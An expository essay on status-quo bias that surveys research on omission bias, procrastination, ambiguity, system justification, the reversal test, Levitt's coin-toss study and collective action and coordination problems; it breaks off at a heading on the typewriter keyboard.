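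People may also stay put because they expect to regret a mistake more if they made it by acting. In a question from Kahneman and Tversky, one investor owns shares in company A and considers switching to company B, but decides against it. A second investor switches from B to A. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 richer with B. Both now own A and missed the same gain, but 92% of respondents thought the investor who had switched would feel more regret.

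A related pattern is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine an epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but would itself kill some children. People were asked how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would accept and still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to give the child the best chance of survival should have accepted up to nine. Many set a much lower limit, on average about five. Someone with a limit of five would refuse a vaccine that killed six in 10,000, even though the disease would kill ten. Some explained that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine, but less responsible, or not responsible at all, for a death from the disease.

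Later evidence for this reluctance is less clear. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the form of the questions had produced much of it. When they asked in other ways, they found little sign of a general bias, although people's choices did correlate with the regret they expected to feel. Ritov and Baron responded with new data that showed the bias on average, but with large differences between people. In 2022 Yeung and colleagues pooled 21 samples from studies of all kinds of omission bias. The average effect was a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some signs of publication bias. It was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions, which suggests the bias may most affect people who must answer to others, such as officials and managers.

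Doing nothing usually preserves the status quo, so most experiments cannot separate a dislike of acting from a dislike of change. Ritov and Baron tried to separate them in 1992 with stories in which a change would happen unless somebody prevented it. People reacted more strongly to a bad result that came from acting, even when acting had kept things as they were. Maurice Schweitzer found in 1994 that people disliked both acting and change. To the extent that people dislike acting, they should accept a change that happens without any action on their part, as most employees do when their company enrols them in a pension. Loss aversion does not predict this if employees see the contributions as lost pay.

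### Effort, attention and procrastination

Not looking for a better option can be sensible, but it is harder to explain why people put off a change they have already decided would be good for them. In 1991, the economist George Akerlof described a time when he was living in India and had to send a box of clothes to a colleague in the United States. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next day.

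The usual explanation is present bias, which means giving more weight to today than to any later day. Suppose that moving the savings in the earlier example takes $50 worth of effort and brings in $400 a year, or about $1.10 a day. The saver counts anything that happens after today at 80% of its value. $50 of effort tomorrow feels like $40, so waiting a day seems to save her $10. She decides to wait until tomorrow because that $10 outweighs the $1.10 of lost interest, which feels like 88 cents.

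The next day she faces the same figures and makes the same decision. After ten years she has lost about $4,000 to avoid an hour of paperwork, although each day's delay cost her no more than $1.10. She waits whenever (1 − β) × *c* is greater than β × *g*, where *c* is the effort, *g* is the daily gain, and β is the weight she gives to later days. With her values of *c* and β, she would act only if the gain exceeded $12.50 a day, or about $4,560 a year.

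She keeps delaying only if she believes each day that she will act the next. If she realised that she would never act, she would compare $50 of effort with years of extra interest and move the money at once. A deadline would also make her act, because waiting would then mean losing the whole gain. Without a deadline, this kind of delay can continue for as long as conditions stay stable.

Carroll and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its pension plan, with no default. After three months 69% had joined, compared with 41% of employees hired after the company dropped the requirement and let people sign up when they liked. The requirement made people consider the question by a deadline, but it did not make saving more attractive or remove the loss of take-home pay, so delay and inattention probably account for most of the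 28-point difference.

Having more options can make it harder to leave the status quo. Redelmeier and Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with a painful hip whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. 53% made the referral without starting a drug when there was one left to try, and 72% did when there were two. Some doctors apparently found it hard to choose between the two drugs and so prescribed neither. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule did not change with the number of options. However, *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) cites experiments by Dean and by Ren in which the bias itself was smaller, and sometimes absent, when there were fewer options.

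### Doubt about the new option

People generally know more about what they have than about what might replace it. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the odds are known and "ambiguity" when they are not. Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a person who does not know the odds considers a range of possible odds and leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under all of them.

Maltz and Romagnoli tested this with 143 students at New York University. The students repeatedly chose between various gambles and one that paid $10 or $4, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. They then received that gamble and faced the same choices again. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour. In others, the last digits of a stock index that day determined the mix, so nobody could know it beforehand. The table shows how much more often students chose the $10-or-$4 gamble once they owned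 it.

| Gamble the student owned | Alternative with known odds | Alternative with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 4 points (could be chance) | 12 points |
| Unknown odds | 10 points | 1 point (could be chance) |

Students favoured their own gamble only when they knew the odds of one option but not the other. Loss aversion should have produced a bias in all four cases, and Bewley's theory allows for one in all but the first. Students even kept a gamble with unknown odds when the alternative's odds were known, although someone who merely disliked ambiguity would have been glad to switch. Maltz and Romagnoli suspect that the bias comes from the difficulty of comparing unlike options. With only 31 to 43 students in each group, they could have missed a small bias in the other cases. The bias they did find was modest, and an alternative had to pay about 5 or 6% more on average to offset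 it.

Being unsure of one's own preferences may have a similar effect. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) proposes a model in which people are unsure how much one good is worth to them in terms of another, and so act cautiously. If someone thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $7, they will not sell it for less than $7 if they own it, or pay more than $3 if they don't. These prices are close to those in the Simon Fraser experiment, even though this person weighs gains and losses equally. The model also allows the endowment effect and loss aversion in bets to be unrelated, as Chapman and colleagues found with the lottery tickets.

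If this is right, information should help. Someone who tries the better office for a month will have a much clearer idea of what it is worth to her, but if she strongly dislikes losing her short commute, she might dislike it just as much after the month.

### Defending existing arrangements as fair

System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, is specific to social arrangements, unlike the causes so far. According to the theory, people want to believe that the system they live under is fair and legitimate, because this belief makes life feel more orderly and less distressing. They may therefore defend the system even when it works against them, and find fault with the alternatives.

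On this account, people should warm to an outcome as it becomes harder to avoid. Before the 2000 American presidential election, researchers told people that one candidate or the other was likely to win, and both Republicans and Democrats then judged the likely winner more favourably. Kristin Laurin later found that San Franciscans' opinion of a ban on plastic water bottles improved once it was in force. The motive that leads people to defend an old arrangement may also help them accept a new one soon after it starts.

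The most disputed claim is that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system more strongly than those who benefit from it. Mark Brandt tested it in 2013 with American and international surveys covering about 150,000 people and found little support. Where status made a difference, higher-status people generally trusted the system more. Critics have also suggested that members of low-status groups say what they think others expect. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argue that people may support an unequal system because they hope to rise within it, an explanation that requires no separate motive to defend the system. There is better evidence that people adjust their opinions to what they cannot change than that they are attached to arrangements that harm them.

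### When more is at stake

Effort should matter less as the gain grows, because filling in a form takes about as long whether it brings in $400 or $40,000. The saver who puts off a gain of $1.10 a day would act immediately for $100 a day. Inattention should weaken for the same reason, but only if people have some idea of what they are missing. Gal's inertia should also fade, since it holds people only until they have a good enough reason to move.

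Loss aversion does not fade in this way, because it depends on the ratio of gains to losses. With a λ of 2, an exchange of 10,000 for 15,000 feels like −5,000, and the person refuses it just as she refused 10 for 15. Loss aversion may even be stronger with larger amounts. In a 2007 study by Harinck and colleagues, small gains had more impact than small losses. But loss aversion would not make someone with a λ of 2 refuse a change whose gains to her were three times her losses, however large the losses.

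Expected regret probably grows with the stakes, and people in the vaccination studies were imagining a child's death. Doubt about the new option can shrink or grow with the size of the change. A larger gain makes it more worthwhile to investigate, but a big change, such as moving abroad, is often hard to try out first. System justification has no obvious connection with the amount of money involved and should depend more on whether people think they could ever live under a different arrangement.

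## How can bias be told apart from good reasons to stay put?

People who turn down a promising change are sometimes right. They may have noticed a drawback its supporters left out, or be waiting for information that would make the decision much safer. But someone who simply dislikes change can give the same reasons, so to recognise bias we need to know when each reason holds.

### Waiting to learn more

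Suppose a town can spend $60 million on a new kind of sewage works that has an even chance of working. If it works, it will save $10 million a year until the site closes in 20 years, or $200 million in all. If it fails, it will save nothing, and the town cannot get its money back. Ignoring interest, building now is worth 0.5 × 200 − 60, or $40 million on average.

Waiting a year would be even better than building now, because a neighbouring town has just finished a plant of this kind and by then everyone will know whether it works. A council that waits will build only if the design has succeeded, and will then collect 19 years of savings. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (190 − 60), or $65 million on average, which is $25 million more than building now. Economists call this advantage of being able to decide later, with better information, "option value".

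Let *p* be the chance of success, *K* the cost that the town could not recover after a failure, and *B* one year's benefit. By waiting, the town avoids an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *K*, here $30 million, and gives up an average benefit of *p* × *B*, here $5 million. Waiting is better when the loss avoided is greater than the benefit given up.

If the design were 95% likely to work, waiting would avoid an average loss of $3 million but give up $9.5 million in savings, so the town should build at once. It should also build at once if it could resell a failed plant for $55 million. If no neighbour were trying the design, the council would learn nothing by waiting a year and would lose $5 million on average. Delay can also cause permanent damage, for instance if the old works are killing a lake.

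Option value can justify postponing a change but not rejecting it. Once the neighbour's plant has succeeded, building is worth $130 million, so a council that still wants to wait needs another reason.

### The cost of switching

Switching costs are a good reason to stay put when they exceed the gain, but people often count the gain over too short a period. Bostrom and Ord point out that the cost of a transition comes once, while the benefit may be permanent. A reform that costs $500 million and brings in $40 million a year pays for itself in twelve and a half years. That is a short time for a country, even if it is a long time for a government facing an election. The cost may also fall if the change can wait until old equipment needs replacing anyway.

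Money already spent on the present system is gone whether or not the town switches, so it is not a switching cost. Nebel notes that many philosophers and economists think such sunk costs give no reason to continue.

Nebel also has a thought experiment that helps show whether someone's real objection to a reform is the expense and effort of switching. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie would reverse the road signs and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. If someone would refuse a reform even from the genie, the expense and effort of switching were not their only reason.

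### Practices whose purpose nobody remembers

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over the ages. In 1929, G. K. Chesterton turned this idea into a rule, now called "Chesterton's fence". Under this rule, a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road may not remove it until he has found out what it was for.

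The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, by scraping, grating and washing it, then leaving parts of it to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook who only boiled it would notice nothing wrong, but enough poison would remain to harm her family over the years. The women do not know the chemistry and could not have explained why the two days mattered.

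The argument is strong here because the harm is slow and hard to trace, and because many generations had a chance to discover a safe method. It is weaker for a practice that has never had to compete with another, or that survives because it suits the people with the power to end it. A practice can also outlive the conditions that made it useful. Chesterton's rule requires reformers to investigate, which they can do by looking into why the practice began and what happened in places that gave it up. The rule does not support someone who keeps objecting regardless of the findings.

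### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check an objection for bias without knowing the objector's psychology. It applies to changes in an amount that could go up or down. Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some critics think the overall results would be bad because, for instance, people might become more competitive or invent more dangerous weapons.

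The first step is to ask these critics whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Someone who says yes has a consistent view, however unpopular. Most would say no, and so are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. The next step is to ask why. Only a few of the possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were one of them. If the critics cannot explain the coincidence, we have grounds to suspect status-quo bias, though not proof of it.

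Some objections to change pass the reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he wants parents to be more open to whatever children they get. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a change in the other direction. The US President's Council on Bioethics had more trouble with the test. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council raised many worries about longer lives, but said that it would not favour shorter ones and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both changes would be bad, the council should have explained why.

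The coincidence is less surprising when somebody has already adjusted the amount. A baker who has experimented for years with the salt in her bread is probably right when she says that either more or less would make it worse. Bostrom and Ord remark that the test may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, perhaps because people have more experience thinking about policy changes. They also accept that the test is less informative about very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise. For example, it does not apply to a choice with no opposite direction, such as whether to replace juries with judges.

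### Adaptation, transition costs and risk

A critic can try to explain the coincidence by arguing that we are adapted to the present level. Natural selection has probably given us hearts of the right size for our bodies, since people with badly proportioned hearts would have left fewer children. But Bostrom and Ord doubt that this applies to intelligence. Conditions have changed since we evolved. Our taste for sugar, for example, helped when food was scarce but now contributes to diabetes. Similarly, larger brains need more food and make births more dangerous, but these drawbacks matter much less today than they once did. Selection may also never have produced the best version of a trait, and it favours traits that leave more descendants, which don't always make lives go well.

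The same doubts apply to institutions as to the traits, and institutions have had far less time to adapt. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that the inclination to keep things as they are may itself have adaptive value. That would be a reason not to dismiss the inclination without examining it, but a tendency that helps on average can still mislead in a particular case.

People may also oppose a change because of its transition costs. If everyone became four inches taller, we would need to alter clothes, vehicles and buildings, and would gain nothing obvious in return. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a good reason to leave height alone. They think the costs of adjusting to greater intelligence, such as rewriting school curricula, would be small compared with the permanent benefits. But they admit that nobody can add up every cost and that bias could affect the estimate.

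The third explanation is risk. If the possible gain is small and the possible loss is very large, leaving things alone may be prudent. Bostrom and Ord reply that results can also turn out much better than anyone expected. If our distant ancestors had debated whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, they could not have foreseen literature or music. Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

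The sewage works are an exception to that last claim. Building them had a positive expected value, but waiting was better because the change was irreversible and more information was coming. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone does not justify refusing a change permanently, but it can justify delaying one.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord added a second test to deal more directly with transition costs and risk. Suppose the water supply is contaminated with a chemical that will cause mild brain damage and that nobody can remove. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would say we should use it.

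Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If we do nothing, our brains will recover, and because the therapy is permanent, we will end up more intelligent than before the accident. It seems absurd to put poison in the water to prevent this. If we wouldn't, we have accepted a world in which people are more intelligent than they are now, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that we have a strong reason to use the therapy even if no accident ever happens.

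The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and the result of doing nothing. In the first part, people must act to keep the present level, and in the second, the level rises if they do nothing. A person who cares only about keeping the level should want to poison the water, and hardly anyone does. When we decide against poisoning it, we also weigh the disruption and risks of living among more intelligent people, so a critic cannot later object that we overlooked them.

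The test leaves out the cost of the therapy. Suppose the therapy costs $100 billion, the brain damage would do $120 billion of harm, and the extra intelligence would be worth $60 billion. We should buy the therapy to prevent the damage. When the chemical disappears, we should keep the extra intelligence, since we have already paid for it. But without the accident, we would be spending $100 billion to gain $60 billion. Bostrom and Ord avoid the problem by assuming that the therapy is affordable. Many real reforms are expensive to introduce, and for them the test shows only that the new arrangement would be better once it was in place.

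### Valuing what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a different reason for refusing to change. He argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. On this view, valuing a thing properly means valuing that particular thing, not just the amount of good it contains. We may also value something because of its special relation to us.

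Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Nobody thinks the new children make up for the loss, however admirable they are. Cohen extends something like this attitude to works of art, institutions and ways of life.

If Cohen is right, people can sometimes pass the reversal test without claiming that the present level is ideal. Someone might oppose both more and less intelligence because either change would damage an existing culture that is worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defense of the status quo, because the benefits of a change may outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. That reason also doesn't apply to existing things that are bad. For example, a custom that lets husbands dominate their wives does not become worth preserving just because some of the wives have come to prefer it.

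Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases too. They can count an object's history as part of its value, so that a perfect copy of an old painting is worth less than the original. A more complete account of what a replacement would lack would then make a separate principle in favour of existing things unnecessary.

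Both views imply that asking "Would you still prefer this if it were not the status quo?" does not settle whether someone is biased. Someone may have good reason to stay in an old house they have grown fond of, even though they might not choose it if they were buying today. The relevant question is whether the change would destroy something that people value for its own sake, which is more likely with a cathedral or a language than with a refuse collection contract. People who value something this way should also be willing to go to some trouble to protect it, for instance from a flood, whereas someone who merely dislikes acting would not.

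### What happens when undecided people change

These tests examine people's reasons. Another approach is to see whether people who make a change are glad they did, and undecided people are especially useful for this. An unbiased person is undecided when switching would leave them neither better nor worse off. A biased person also counts an imagined extra downside, *b* in the notation used earlier, so they are undecided when switching would actually leave them better off by *b*.

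To find such people for *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) launched a website in January 2013 that offered to make hard decisions by tossing a virtual coin. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or get a tattoo. For most questions, heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least two months. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed participants after two months and again after six.

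A surprising number of participants followed the coin toss. On questions that people outside the study rated as important, heads made participants about 11 percentage points more likely to report a change. Those who changed were about one point happier on a ten-point scale after six months, but this alone does little to prove that the change made them happier, because they were also younger and less likely to be married than those who did not change.

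Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, since only chance separated the two groups. His estimates imply that, six months after a toss on an important question, the heads group was about a quarter of a point happier. If the toss affected happiness only by persuading those 11 people in every 100 to change, they must have gained an average of about 2.2 points each (with a margin of error from roughly 0.9 to 3.4). After two months, their estimated gain was only about half a point and could have been due to chance. For less important decisions, Levitt found no clear gain at either time.

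The method magnifies any mistake. Suppose getting heads cheered people up by a twentieth of a point for some reason other than making a change, perhaps because it felt like encouragement. Dividing by 0.11 would turn that into nearly half a point of apparent benefit from changing. The estimates for single decisions are even less reliable. The estimated gain from quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale, and the margin of error covers almost the whole scale.

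The participants were also unusual. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics series, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were willing to consider letting a coin settle a dilemma. Such people may be worse than most at making up their minds, and so more likely to have put off a change too long. Levitt replies that if so, those who made a change should have been much happier within two months, and they were not. But people who have just left a job or a partner may need longer than that to feel the benefit.

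Many participants never answered the later surveys. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The second number is lower partly because the study ended before some people were due for the six-month survey. To check the answers, he had asked participants to name a friend or relative he could also survey, and about 30% did. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, and he calculates that this could account for a quarter or more of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at six months. It would have been a more serious problem if happy people had replied more often after heads than after tails. He found no sign of this, but the groups he compared had only about 100 to 150 people each at six months. Friends' ratings confirmed that people who made a change were happier, but there were too few ratings to confirm that the change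 had caused it.

In the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt's rule of thumb is to choose the change if you cannot decide. The study gives this advice some support for people who are truly undecided about something important. It does not apply to people who are content with their job or marriage, since they had no reason to visit the study's website. Levitt also did not count the happiness of the partners whom participants left, so a change that was good for the participant may not have been good overall.

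Much of the bias in people's behavior was also temporary. After two months, only half of those whose coin toss came up for change had made the change, while three-quarters of those whose toss came up for staying put had stayed. By six months, about 60% of each group had followed the coin. Many participants apparently needed more time, which fits procrastination better than a lasting attachment to the status quo.

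### When people want something else

People may refuse a reform because it doesn't interest them, rather than by mistake or out of caution. In the blog post *Social Innovation Disinterest Puzzle*, the economist Robin Hanson describes moving from physics and software into social science in 1993 and expecting to find people just as eager for better designs. He found them far less interested, even in simple, well-argued proposals.

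Hanson does not think switching costs explain the slow adoption of social reforms. People could try many reforms cheaply, starting with laboratory experiments and small field trials, and they have often paid a great deal to test new machines. Nor does he think disagreement about values explains it, since people also have conflicting interests in which machines to adopt. His explanation is that people are less honest about what they want from social arrangements than from machines. Suppose parents say they want a school that teaches well, but mainly want one whose name will impress employers. A proposal to double what pupils learn would not give them the prestige they are after, so they would not get round to supporting it, though they would not openly oppose it.

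One of the post's readers offers a simpler explanation. Buyers of a new device know roughly how much they were losing by using their old one, while hardly anyone knows how much they lose from a poor voting system or a badly designed contract. If so, people should take more interest in reform where the losses from the present arrangement are easy to see. Hanson adds that an idea attracts more interest when its supporters present it as technology rather than social reform. This may not help his case, because the idea would serve the same motives under either name.

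Hanson presents no data that would separate hidden motives from status-quo bias, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. People founding a new town or company have no existing arrangement to be attached to. If bias is the problem, they should be much more willing to adopt the better design, as new employees at Harvard were more willing to choose the newer health plans. If hidden motives are the problem, founders should be as uninterested as everyone else. A reform that served the real motive, while letting people keep professing the official one, should be popular if hidden motives are the problem, but should still meet resistance if bias is. After a reform is imposed, biased people should come to favour it because it is now the status quo, whereas people with hidden motives should try to get round it.

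The answer affects whether the reform is beneficial. If parents want prestige, better teaching is worth less to them than its supporters think. Pupils may still gain a great deal from it, as patients may from better care in a hospital with the same problem.

### Questions to ask about a refusal

- What will we learn by waiting, by what date, and could we undo the change if it failed?
- Would the objectors still refuse if switching were free?
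- Has anyone found out why the present arrangement began, and how places without it manage?
- If more would be worse, would less be better? If not, what makes the present level the best one?
- Would people starting afresh choose this arrangement? If they would not, does it contain something valuable that a replacement would destroy?
- Does the reform offer what people actually want from the institution, or only what they say they want?
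- What evidence would persuade the objectors to change their minds?

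## Why do people who would all gain from a change fail to bring it about?

Free riding and coordination failure can each stall a change that nobody is biased against. The two look alike from outside because in both cases people stay in an arrangement they would all like to leave. We can tell them apart by asking what one person would do if everyone else acted. A free rider would still rather leave the work to the others, while someone held back by a coordination failure would join them at once.

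### Small shares of a large gain

Suppose again that a change would give 10 million people €20 a year each, but this time the losses fall on ten firms, at €5 million a year each. Society as a whole would gain €150 million a year.

A citizen who spends €50 worth of time and money campaigning for the change raises its chance of success by one in a million. The change would be worth €150 million a year to society, so the expected benefit of her effort from a single year is €150, three times what she spent. But she would gain only €20 a year herself, so her own expected benefit is €0.00002 for one year and just €0.0004 for twenty. She would break even only if the change were worth €50 million to her.

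A firm that can cut the change's chance of success by ten percentage points gains a tenth of €5 million, or €500,000, so it has reason to spend almost that much on lobbyists. On average, its campaign would save the ten firms €5 million in total and cost the citizens €20 million. If every citizen gave €1, they would have €10 million to spend, twice what the firms stand to gain from the campaign, but no single citizen has a reason to give.

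Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups fail to act in their common interest even when all the members agree on what they want and how to get it. In a group of millions, he said, nobody notices one missing contribution, so members need not fear that withholding theirs will make others give up too. He also pointed out that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary payments instead of taxes, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and a shared culture, and nearly everyone benefits from law and order.

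Voting is easier to explain because it takes so little time and effort that many people ignore both. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that most people in eighteenth-century England would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have paid twenty shillings for it. Similarly, a public that would vote for a change may do nothing to get it onto the ballot.

### When groups do act

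The ten firms also have a common interest, and each would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. If the campaign costs €200,000, any one firm would gain even if it paid the full cost, and the other nine could free ride. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged". If the campaign costs €2 million, no firm will pay for it alone, but all ten would gain by contributing €200,000 each. In such an "intermediate" group, members can see who has paid. They may reach an agreement or keep bargaining until it is too late. The 10 million citizens form what he calls a "latent" group, in which no one person's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone.

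Small groups also tend to do less than would be best for them. A firm that pays for a campaign alone will stop spending when another euro would bring it less than a euro, even if the other nine firms would gain several. The largest members often pay most of the cost. About 5% of the members of America's National Association of Manufacturers provided about half of its money.

American lobbying records from the late 1940s fit this pattern. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of registered lobbies, 825 represented business. Most trade associations were small, and of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Farmers were the largest group in the country's early history, but they had no lasting national organisation until after the Civil War. In a 1982 book, Olson argued that organised groups of this kind accumulate in stable societies.

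Businesses also have more money than farm labourers, so wealth rather than group size might explain the number of business lobbies. But wealth does not easily explain why, as Olson describes, single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole, a very large group, failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare.

Large groups can still organise if they give members something that outsiders do not get, which Olson calls a "selective incentive". American doctors had good reason to join the American Medical Association whatever they thought of its politics, because it helped defend them against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. Its political power was a by-product of these services. University professors had no comparable lobby. Olson thought this was mainly because independent learned societies, rather than the professors'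 political association, ran their journals and conferences. A selective incentive can also be a penalty, such as losing a job for not joining a union.

A consumers' association could raise money for the €20 reform in this way, for example by selling a magazine of product tests. But its subscribers would be paying for the tests, so its leaders could not learn from its income which reforms would do the most good. Groups without a useful service to sell may have no organisation. Olson's examples of these "forgotten groups" include taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers.

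### Why people cooperate more than Olson predicted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought this theory was too pessimistic. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she points out that many people vote, pay their taxes honestly and work for voluntary associations. She also reviews many experiments in which people can give money to a common fund.

In a typical public goods game, ten players have 10 units each. If a player puts her 10 units into the shared fund, every player, including her, receives 5. Contributing therefore leaves her 5 units worse off, and someone who cares only about her own winnings should give nothing. But if all ten contribute everything, each leaves with 50 units instead of 10.

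In the first round, players usually give 40% to 60% of what they have. Contributions then fall if the game continues, and when players know which round is the last, more than 70% of them give nothing in it. If players can talk face to face, they contribute much more, right to the end, even though nobody can enforce their promises. Many will also spend their own money to punish players who gave too little.

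Ostrom concludes that many people are "conditional cooperators", who will do their part as long as enough others do theirs. In one experiment, 136 people played a two-person game in which a player could earn substantially more by betraying a partner who cooperated, but 40% said they preferred mutual cooperation to that outcome, and another 27% were indifferent between the two. This preference can weaken when others don't cooperate. In a later experiment, 72 people played 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom didn't cooperate, and by the end only 19% preferred mutual cooperation.

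Communities around the world have used this willingness to manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Ostrom finds that the communities whose arrangements last for generations have clear rules about who belongs, let users help write the rest, and choose their own monitors. They punish first offences mildly and later ones more heavily. In a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules.

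These results are hard to apply to 10 million people. A citizen who spends €50 on the campaign produces an average of €200 in benefits for her fellow citizens, four times her cost, and a player in the experiment produces five times hers. But the player gets half of her contribution back, while the citizen gets back almost nothing. Citizens also can't all meet face to face or find out who stayed at home. The experiments are good evidence that Olson underestimated people's willingness to contribute in small groups, but weaker evidence about a nationwide campaign.

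Mass movements are a more direct challenge to Olson's theory. He admitted that it was of little help in explaining people who act from religious or ideological conviction, and suggested looking to psychology instead. He expected mass movements to be more common in times of upheaval than in stable, apathetic societies. Yet by the time his book appeared in 1965, the civil rights movement had already brought huge crowds onto the streets of the United States, a country with a stable government. Marchers risked their jobs and safety for rights that Black Americans would enjoy whether or not they had marched.

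Research that Ostrom cites helps to explain how such movements form. Dennis Chong's 1991 study of the civil rights movement describes organisers looking for ways to assure people that many others would take part. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, who studied the East German protests of 1989, found that it mattered whether people belonged to churches and other groups that had committed to protest together. This partly fits Olson's argument, because a congregation is small enough for its members to notice an absence. But people also marched because they thought it was right, and a calculation based on each person's small share of the gain leaves out that motive. People are much less likely to feel this way about saving €20 a year than about the right to vote.

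The problem is also different for Ostrom's conditional cooperators. Someone who will join a campaign only if a hundred thousand others do doesn't want to free ride, but she lacks assurance that the others will join.

### When nobody wants to move first

Many changes bring benefits only once many people have made them. Suppose every clinic in a country uses the same system for exchanging patient records, and a better system becomes available. Let *x* be the share of clinics on the new system. A clinic gets a benefit of 6(1 − *x*) from using the old system, which falls as others leave, or 10*x* − 1 from using the new one, which rises as others join.

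| Share on the new system | Benefit to a clinic on the old system | Benefit to a clinic on the new system | Average for all clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 7 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If all the clinics moved, each would get 9 instead of 6, but a clinic that moved alone would go from 6 to −1. A clinic gains by switching only when 10*x* − 1 is greater than 6(1 − *x*), so *x*, the share of clinics on the new system, must be above 7/16, or about 44%. If enthusiasts persuade 30% of clinics to try the new system, those clinics will get 2 while the rest get 4.2, and they will be tempted to go back. If half the clinics move, the others will want to follow. A trial can therefore fail because it was too small, even when the new system is better.

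The average benefit also falls during the transition, from 6 to 3.4 when about 40% of clinics have moved, and does not return to 6 until about 81% have. If all the clinics changed on the same day, they would avoid these losses. They would also have no reason to go back, so nobody would need to police the new arrangement. An agreement to contribute to a campaign is harder to keep, because each member still saves money by breaking it.

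### When full information solves the problem

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard in this way, a problem they called "excess inertia". They first showed that it cannot happen if the firms decide one after another, all prefer the new standard, and all know that the others prefer it.

If all the other clinics have already moved, the last one to decide will join them, because it gets 9 by joining and almost nothing by staying. The clinic before it can foresee this and will also join. The same reasoning applies to each earlier clinic, so the first can move, confident that the rest will follow.

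Doubt about what others want can break this chain. Suppose there are only two clinics and neither knows whether the other wants the new system. Each gets 9 if both move and 6 if both stay, and a clinic that moves alone gets −1. If the chance that the other will follow is *q*, a clinic that moves first gets 9*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 6 only if *q* is above 0.7. If both clinics want the system but each thinks the other is only 60% likely to follow, both will wait and each will miss a gain of 3.

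Two clinics that both want to switch to a new standard could coordinate with a telephone call, because neither has a reason to lie about what it wants. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make a switch less likely when firms disagree. A firm that prefers the old standard can announce that it will not follow, and so discourage another firm whose switch would have led it to switch too.

Farrell and Saloner's next article, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), starts with many people already using the old product and unable to all change at once. Early adopters then bear more than their share of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else. Full information does not solve this, because the losses are real even if everybody knows they will end. A clinic that was certain the whole country would eventually move would still do best to wait until 44% had done so, as long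 as moving later cost no more. Early adopters would benefit the other clinics, and each clinic would like to free ride on that benefit.

Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite error, "excess momentum". Once 80% of clinics have switched, the benefit to the rest falls from 6 to 1.2. Those who switch ignore this loss, so a population can abandon an old system too readily. The need for compatibility therefore does not always protect the status quo. However, a company that sells the old product can influence the result in its favor, and a temporary price cut may be enough to keep a new rival out permanently.

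### The typewriter keyboard

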